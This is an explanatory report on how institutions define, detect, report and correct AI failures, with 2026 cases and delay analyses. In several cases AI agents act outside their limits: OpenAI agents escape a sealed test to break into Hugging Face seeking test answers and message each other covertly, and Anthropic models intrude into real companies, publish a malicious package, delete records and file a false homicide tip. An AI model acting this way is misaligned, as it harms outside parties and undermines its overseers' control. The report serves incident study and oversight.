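# How institutions detect, report and correct AI failures

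## What counts as an AI failure and what institutions do about it

In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while its developer OpenAI was using it to research medical spending. In September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, and the agency took the portal offline five days later, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

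Companies and public bodies deal with a failure like this in six steps. Someone notices it (detection) and tells the people who can act on it or who were harmed by it (notification). The recipients decide how urgent it is (triage), look for the cause (investigation) and remove it (correction). Somebody then checks that the correction held. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole field "AI incident governance". It argues that testing before release is not enough, because a system in daily use faces attacks and is used in ways that no tester foresaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds an argument from "normal accident theory", a school of thought about industrial disasters, that severe accidents will eventually happen in any sufficiently complex system.

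### Who acts at each step

Detection falls mostly to the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work, because they hold the logs. OpenAI itself found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed past agent runs. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that once a model reaches the public through cloud providers and other companies' products, no single organisation sees every sign of trouble. Sometimes the injured party or a journalist notices the failure first.

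A developer may notify several parties about an AI failure. OpenAI wrote to the injured party, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. A developer might also have to tell a regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Or it might tell an AI institute, a government body that tests models and gives advice, usually without power to give orders. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) reports to a market surveillance authority, which is a national regulator. High-risk is a legal category that includes AI for recruitment and credit scoring. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

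An incident is often triaged more than once. OpenAI sorts what it calls misalignment incidents into three tracks by how much investigation each needs before publication, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The institution that receives the report then triages it again with less information. Services Australia found OpenAI's email during a daily check of an inbox for security tips from the public, and later rated the incident's impact "low".

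The developer and the injured party do most of the investigating and correcting, and a regulator can press them or act itself. In the Australian case, the agency's penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weak points) helped confirm the hole. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence service, and closed the portal the same day, then kept reviewing logs for days afterwards. Correcting a failure before the investigation ends is often sensible, but it can destroy evidence. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider must investigate and correct without delay, but it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could spoil a later analysis of the causes. The Commission gives overwriting log files as one example.

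*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes how to do the last step. The practices are voluntary and come from three American agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks; and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. According to the National Law Review's summary (2026), before anyone restarts an agent, the developer should test its monitors and shutdown mechanisms and verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions against them. In the title, "super intelligence" simply means "artificial intelligence". A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new phrase, as ExecutiveGov's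 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

### What enters the chain

None of these steps begins unless somebody classes the event as something worth handling, and official bodies draw that line in quite different places.

The broadest harm-based definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

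- injury or harm to people's health, including psychological harm;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial and reputational loss to an organisation.

Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction, and so can harm that occurs before release, for example if a developer infringes copyright in training a model. Perset and Aranda use the term AI hazard for an event that could plausibly have led to one of these harms but did not, including near misses. Their most severe categories are serious AI incidents and, above those, AI disasters, which disrupt a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. These definitions impose no duties. The OECD's introduction to them, *Name it to tame it*, presents them as a shared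 vocabulary from which each government can choose what to address.

The EU's narrower definition does trigger a legal duty. Under it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Under the "but for" test the European Commission proposes, the AI system caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without the incident. A doctor's wrong diagnosis therefore counts if a faulty AI reading of a scan led to it, even though the doctor made the decision.

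The legal text does not use the word "serious" for breaches of fundamental rights, so the Commission interprets it as if it did. Only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale are reportable, because otherwise authorities would receive many reports that require no action. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity meets this test. The draft is not entirely consistent, because its examples of indirect harm include a bank refusing one person a loan because of a wrong credit score, and a single refusal does not seem to be large-scale.

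Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft has a more basic flaw, because it assumes that one system fails on one occasion. They cite the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit agreement. No single system malfunctioned, so it is hard to say which provider should report. The OECD's wording fits such cases better because it covers a series of events and the interaction of several systems.

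California aims at a much smaller class of events. Its law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
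2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has since adopted the same definition.

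The American agencies defined a control incident in October 2026 as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or its measures for human oversight. The definition does not require harm. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent follows commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. They contrast the term with the older "cybersecurity incident", in which a computer system is the target rather than an AI system being the source. The damage from a control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment or move machinery it should not touch. A control near miss is an event that did not become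 a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

This was also a change of approach at NIST. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed dividing the field into attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents". Its working definition of an AI-induced incident still required that the system had caused harm.

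### One break-in under four definitions

Suppose an agent enters a computer system without permission, reads a few internal files that contain nothing personal, and leaves. Nobody suffers any harm.

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | No |
| AI hazard (OECD) | No, plausible harm is enough | Yes, if harm could plausibly have followed |
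| Serious incident (EU) | Yes | No |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Yes, except where a model deceives its developer | Only if the agent also deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose |
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No | Yes, if the action was significant and nobody instructed it |

The Medicare case comes close to this. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". This is close to "uninstructed", so the event looks like a control incident. On the public facts, it is not a critical safety incident under California's definition, because the agent got past another organisation's barriers and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. The OECD category is debatable, because Services Australia lost a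 portal and many hours of staff time. Perset and Aranda count financial loss to organisations, so an assessor could call the event an incident rather than a hazard.

How an institution labels a case affects who hears about it. Services Australia handled the break-in as a cybersecurity matter, which it also was. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said it had not, and that the first effort had gone into getting the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". He was doing his job well by cybersecurity standards, but the institute with the most interest in how AI agents behave had no place in the procedure.

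These sources also use "near miss" differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, alongside events that did harm, and reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system that exists before any event, such as a flaw that nobody has yet triggered. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Under the American agencies' definition, an agent that enters a forbidden system has caused an incident even if it harms nobody, and a near miss would be an agent that almost got in. Adding up near misses from these sources would therefore combine different kinds of events. In the following chapters, "near miss" means an event that could have caused harm but did not, except where the text refers to the American definition.

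Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how much a harm-based definition leaves out. Agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and the maintainer rejected it. The testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the figure doesn't estimate how often commercial products fail. But there was no harm partly because one person rejected the code, which seems a poor reason to keep an event out of the records. The Commission's worry about floods of trivial reports is fair, but it bears more on how authorities sort reports than on whether anyone should record the event.

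None of the definitions settles how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a fault that recurs in a thousand deployments of one model is one incident or a thousand, and when such an incident begins and ends. Without a start date, nobody can say how long a failure lasted.

### Why delay matters

Let T be the time from the start of a failure until a correction takes effect. T is the sum of the times taken to detect the failure, notify someone, triage the report, investigate and correct. Where steps overlap, as they did at Services Australia, the sum should include only the time each one adds to the total. If the correction does not work, T keeps increasing, which is why the chain ends with a check.

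If harm arrives at a constant rate r, as when a recruitment filter wrongly rejects the same number of applicants every day, total harm is rT. Saving a day at any step then prevents the same amount of harm.

Other failures spread, perhaps because more customers adopt a faulty product each week. If the rate starts at r and grows at a continuous rate g, it stands at r·e^(gt) after time t. Adding this up from the start to time T gives

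total harm = (r/g)(e^(gT) − 1).

As g approaches zero, the expression approaches rT, so the constant case is just the limit of the growing one.

A hypothetical failure causes 10 harms a day at first and lasts 84 days, which was the actual time between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's notice, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). If the rate stays constant, the total is 840 harms. If the rate doubles every 14 days, g is ln 2 / 14, or about 0.0495 a day, and r/g is about 202. The rate doubles six times in 84 days, so e^(gT) is 64 and the total is 202 × 63, or about 12,700. Stopping the failure on day 14 instead of day 84 cuts the total to a sixth (140) if the rate is constant, but to roughly a sixtieth (about 200) if it is growing.

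About half of the 12,700 harms occur in the last two weeks. By day 84 the failure is causing 640 harms a day, and one more day adds more than the first four weeks together. If the harm is growing, more of it occurs on each day a report waits in someone's inbox than on any day in the months before the failure was detected.

The formula assumes exponential growth, so it overstates the harm once a failure has affected most of the people or systems it can reach. It also leaves out the harm from acting too fast, for instance when an authority shuts down a useful service over a false alarm.

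The Medicare break-in did not do harm every day either. The agent left, but the hole in the portal remained. In such cases, r can stand for expected daily harm, which is the chance that someone else uses the hole on a given day multiplied by the damage they would do. If that chance were one per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the probability of at least one further intrusion within 84 days would be about 57 per cent.

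## How long detection and notification took in 2026

The 84 days in the Medicare example include two delays. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone who can act on it knows of it. The notification delay is the time from the company's discovery until it tells the authority or the injured party. A company can shorten the detection delay by monitoring its systems more closely, but a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the notification delay.

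The table gives dates for well-documented cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The detection delay runs from the first day of the event until the developer learned of it. Where the published accounts give only a month, the delay is a range. A dash means the accounts don't give the date.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Injured party or government told | Public disclosure | First official involvement | Detection delay | Notification delay |
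|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | — | 182–242 days | 39 days at most |
| Anthropic break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | Questions from members of Congress, after 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| One visa application (Anthropic) | May | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October | White House statement, 9 October | 4–5 months | 1–2 weeks |
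| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Agency closes the portal, 15 September | 54 days at most | 29 days at least |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Victim's report to law enforcement, by 16 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| False homicide tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Police meet Anthropic, 8 October | 72 days | 9 days |
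| 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October | White House statement, 9 October | About 13 months, or 3–9 weeks | 1–2 weeks |

### The victim that noticed first

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is the only injured party in the table known to have noticed the failure before the developer did. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems for serving users. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents escaped from a sealed test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve datasets there and downloaded four private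 code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face probably detected the attack on its first day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and OpenAI dates the end of the intrusion to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

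OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report dates this message to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents tampering with OpenAI's internal research systems, but nobody yet connected this to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The two companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity.

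OpenAI therefore took nine days to find out and less than one to tell the victim. But nine days is the right figure only if the failure began on 11 July, and OpenAI's own chronology contains earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
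- On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI took 55, 23 or 15 days to understand what was happening, depending on which of these warnings is counted as the start. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked at least twice before anything happened to Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. The case is better described as one in which OpenAI detected the problem early and misjudged it. Measuring only from the first day of harm would record it as fairly quick detection.

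### What companies found when they searched their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, starting on 23 July. By the following day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. The search itself took about a day because the evidence was already in Anthropic's records.

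An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Their instructions told the models that everything was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the internet was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the outcomes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
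- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach on 27 July had noticed nothing. PyPI's automatic security checks did catch one symptom, the malicious package, and removed it after roughly an hour. This limited the damage, but it did not alert Anthropic or the victims that an AI test was affecting outside systems.

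In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress later pressed Anthropic about the delay. They point out that the company did not start looking until two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and they complain that it withheld information they had asked for. The first criticism seems fair, since Anthropic writes that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

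Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 test runs missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search had left out a set of records, including those of the break-in, because the company wrongly believed they came from tests without internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, of which the first pass marked 9.2 million for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, more than seven months after it happened.

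The July report also shows that a company that discloses within a week can get things wrong. In it, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation in its September assessment. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessly pursued their task even when harm could follow. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July report did not mention. Anthropic says that wanting to disclose quickly limited its first analysis.

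That was probably the right choice, because the organisations needed to know at once that someone had their credentials, and a correct explanation of the models' reasoning could wait. Anthropic's handling of the deleted records is harder to excuse, unless it had told their owner privately.

OpenAI found the Australian Medicare break-in in a similar way. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team may have known somewhat earlier, so detection took at most 54 days.

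Anthropic searched first for incidents as serious as the summer's break-ins and then for milder ones, according to a passage of its October report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). This order was sensible, but it is part of the reason the less serious cases surfaced later. The 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip therefore reflect its priorities as well as its ability to detect such incidents.

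The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, found unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests and was the first to report them, on 4 August. Detection therefore did not depend on a company's search, and no company had to decide whether to tell the government. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had meant the model to be online, unlike in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

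### From discovery to notice

The longest notification delay that can be dated with any precision is OpenAI's in the Medicare case. The agent entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, and OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The more common figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the US date of the entry, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email.

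At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had documented the incident. In mid-September an employee of the responsible minister's office cited news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The private warning to Services Australia took about 20 business days. The comparison is loose because the published timetable may start from a different point, but a warning to the owner of an insecure system should, if anything, come before a public report.

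The notice had faults besides lateness. It presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to the inbox for public tips. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" and that the manner of notification was unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton complained that the notice was late, incomplete and improperly addressed, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The charge of incompleteness is the most debatable, because the email described what the agent had read and written on the server and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

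Some of the remaining delay occurred in Australia. Staff at Services Australia opened the email on a Friday afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived, and began to validate the claim on Monday. They confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday and closed the portal at 6 p.m. that day, five days and 15 hours after the email arrived. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the case until 19 September.

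The public did not find out until Albanese spoke in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). The government also had some influence over that date. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The portal was offline by then, so secrecy was no longer protecting an open system, though the agency was still checking its logs.

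Anthropic was faster to notify the Philadelphia police, but still took nine days. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description". Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

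A spam filter caught Claude's false tip before it reached any investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they then found it in the website's records (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The filter prevented the harm but also removed the only chance for someone at the police to notice something odd.

Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, then ended the automated test and added a check for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was 81 days, including 72 before Anthropic discovered the tip.

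The visa applications are harder to date. A Claude model under test submitted 20 applications through the public form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported them on 8 October. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, relaying the American outlet Axios, puts the discovery in late September and dates 19 applications to August and one to May, without naming a year. PJ Media, a commentary site that cites a State Department official, places the 19 in August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them in August 2026. This detection was the slowest in the table if PJ Media is right, but among the fastest if HuffPost Greece is.

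On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy, said companies must disclose such incidents immediately, but it named no penalty for failing to do so.

Even if every company had obeyed a rule to notify the injured party within a day of discovery, long delays would have remained, because most of the time passed before the developer knew. The police would have heard of the false tip after 73 days instead of 81, and Services Australia would have heard of the break-in after at most 55 days instead of 83. Hugging Face would not have learned anything sooner.

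The days after discovery can still matter more than one would expect from their number. OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government portal for at least 29 days while the government did not, and an email could have prevented the entire delay. The nine days of silence about a tip in a spam folder exposed the Philadelphia police to much less risk.

### What the sample can and cannot support

The length of most of these delays depends largely on how long before July the event happened, because Anthropic and OpenAI started their large searches after the Hugging Face attack. An April incident found in a July search will show a delay of about three months however capable the searchers are, so the figures do not measure how good each company is at detection. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders, or if OpenAI had not recognised its own agents, the other delays might well have been longer.

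The sample is also biased towards short delays, because it contains only failures that somebody has found. An incident from January that is still undetected has already lasted longer than most of those in the table, but it cannot be included. The average of the known delays therefore probably understates the true average by an unknown amount.

An average would mean little with so few cases from only two developers. The cases come mostly from tests and other internal runs, often with safeguards switched off. The developer had detailed logs of what its agents did, so it could search them retrospectively. A faulty recruitment filter used daily at hundreds of firms leaves no such single record, and the table does not show how long it would take anyone to notice the fault.

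Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and Hugging Face each know when a company contacted them, but only the company knows when it discovered the failure. The discovery date determines how much of the total delay counts as detection and how much as notification. A company that wanted to look prompt could date its discovery from the end of an internal investigation instead of from the first suspicion. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but the division between the two delays is known largely from their own accounts. Outside review has so far been partial. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the warnings of May, June and 5 July.

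Other known cases lack the dates needed for a comparison. Anthropic's October report covers incidents at federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic left unnamed at their request, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The same article mentions unintended contact between OpenAI's agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also describes a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website, presumably by agents linked to OpenAI, that the research lab Transluce recorded.

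## How AI failures are noticed

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of the 2026 incidents by searching their own logs. If hospital software misreads scans or a chatbot gives dangerous advice, no such log may exist, and the people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved.

### The developer's monitors

Developers monitor their systems in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Automatic filters screen prompts and answers in real time, and slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the filters flagged. Staff or software also periodically review stored logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, so these patterns go unnoticed until the next review. Developers can't make every monitor more sensitive, because each alert takes up somebody's time.

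The best evidence on how much such monitors miss comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that the company recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

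This is partly because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ordinary cloud services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. That works well when a server is down, but if a model promptly returns nonsense, no call has failed, and somebody has to read the answer to notice the problem. Such invalid answers made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, and were often reported by users.

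The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, with 11.0% of the incidents they reported being false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Making them more sensitive would have caught more failures but also raised even more false alarms. A wider variety of monitors might have helped more. For every 100 incidents that monitors caught, the AI services had about 26 different monitors, compared with about 74 for the other services.

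These figures come from one company and end in February 2024, so monitoring may well have improved since. They also mostly concern technical faults, which automated monitors should be best at catching. Half of the severe incidents were slow or unavailable services, and about a third were failed deployments. People probably have to report a larger share of harms such as biased decisions, which produce no technical error, though the study doesn't measure this.

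### Deployers, users and injured parties

A user can spot a wrong or offensive answer immediately and complain within minutes, but sees only their own conversations. A deployer can compare complaints from many users, which makes a recurring fault easier to recognise. The deployer may still struggle to explain a sudden change in behaviour, because the developer can alter the model without telling them.

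Many companies collect complaints and bug reports that describe AI failures, though the companies don't call them incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls these "incident analogues". Companies avoid keeping explicit records of harm partly because a court could order them to hand the records over. A company may therefore have good evidence of a failure long before anyone outside hears of it.

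The people harmed by an AI failure have often never used the system. A rejected job applicant cannot see the reasons for the rejection or the other applications, so a biased filter can run for years without any applicant being able to tell. Hugging Face quickly noticed the attack on its systems, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. How quickly injured parties notice a failure depends mostly on whether they can observe the harm and have some reason to suspect an AI system.

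### Outside testers and journalists

Outside testers can find faults that no individual user could detect. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which researchers ran about 20 hours of recorded speech through commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A speaker might have found the software annoying, but only the comparison showed that it worked worse for Black speakers.

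Testers can also catch a fault before it hurts anyone, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with the agents it tested. But they find only what they test for, in the version they test. Without the developer's logs, they can't tell how often a fault occurs in normal use.

Journalists tend to hear about AI failures late because they often depend on a victim, a lawsuit or a police report. Still, the public would know much less without their reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. These filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors and were never meant to alert people to failures, but they are one of the few places where companies must publicly disclose AI risks.

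The press reports some AI failures within days and others only after months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between an incident involving an autonomous vehicle and the report of it. A curve fitted to these delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the average. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day.

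### How public databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor began building in 2018, relies on volunteers and editors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that anyone can submit a case to it or to a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and that submissions to both are reviewed before publication. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents, backed by 5,300 reports. Much of its early collection came from the first three pages of Google search results, and its readers are told to regard it as a record of "public incidents" rather than of all known ones. It also accepts near misses, but these seldom make the news, and Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting them.

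The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the daily procedure:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on those that concern AI, about 1,000 events a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither, using the OECD's definitions.
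3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of the articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that describe the same case.

The OECD monitor processes events from one to four days earlier, so it can list a case within days of the first article. A later article is likely to be listed as a separate event, so one failure can be counted twice when a lawsuit or court ruling brings new coverage. The OECD page gives the usual number of incidents and hazards per day as about 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

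Raw incident totals need a lot of cleaning. In 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues removed entries without actual harm, merged duplicates and were left with 6,129 incidents since 2016 that were not in either of the other two databases. Those two added 2,872, for a total of 9,001.

### Why the counts follow media attention

Even a perfectly cleaned list wouldn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three quantities. In symbols,

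recorded incidents = E × h × p,

where E is how much people use the systems, h is the number of harmful events per use, and p is the chance that a harmful event gets into the database. Suppose that in one year use triples, harm per use halves and growing press interest doubles p. The number of recorded incidents triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), although actual harm has risen by only half and each use has become safer.

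The value of p also differs greatly between kinds of harm. Databases that rely on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harms. By its own account, the AI Incident Database (2026) has many new entries on deepfake scams because the press covers them heavily. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly measures only coverage, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share changes.

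The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only slightly reassuring, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' product launches and stock prices.

Databases influence the press in turn. Early in 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported on it under a headline that called the post a "study", as Abraham and colleagues recount. Further articles inspired by such a story can then end up in the databases.

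### Monitoring incidents as epidemics

Abraham, McGregor and colleagues propose borrowing a method from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act despite late and incomplete case counts, so health agencies sorted the situation into phases and matched measures to each phase. The proposal does the same for each type of AI incident.

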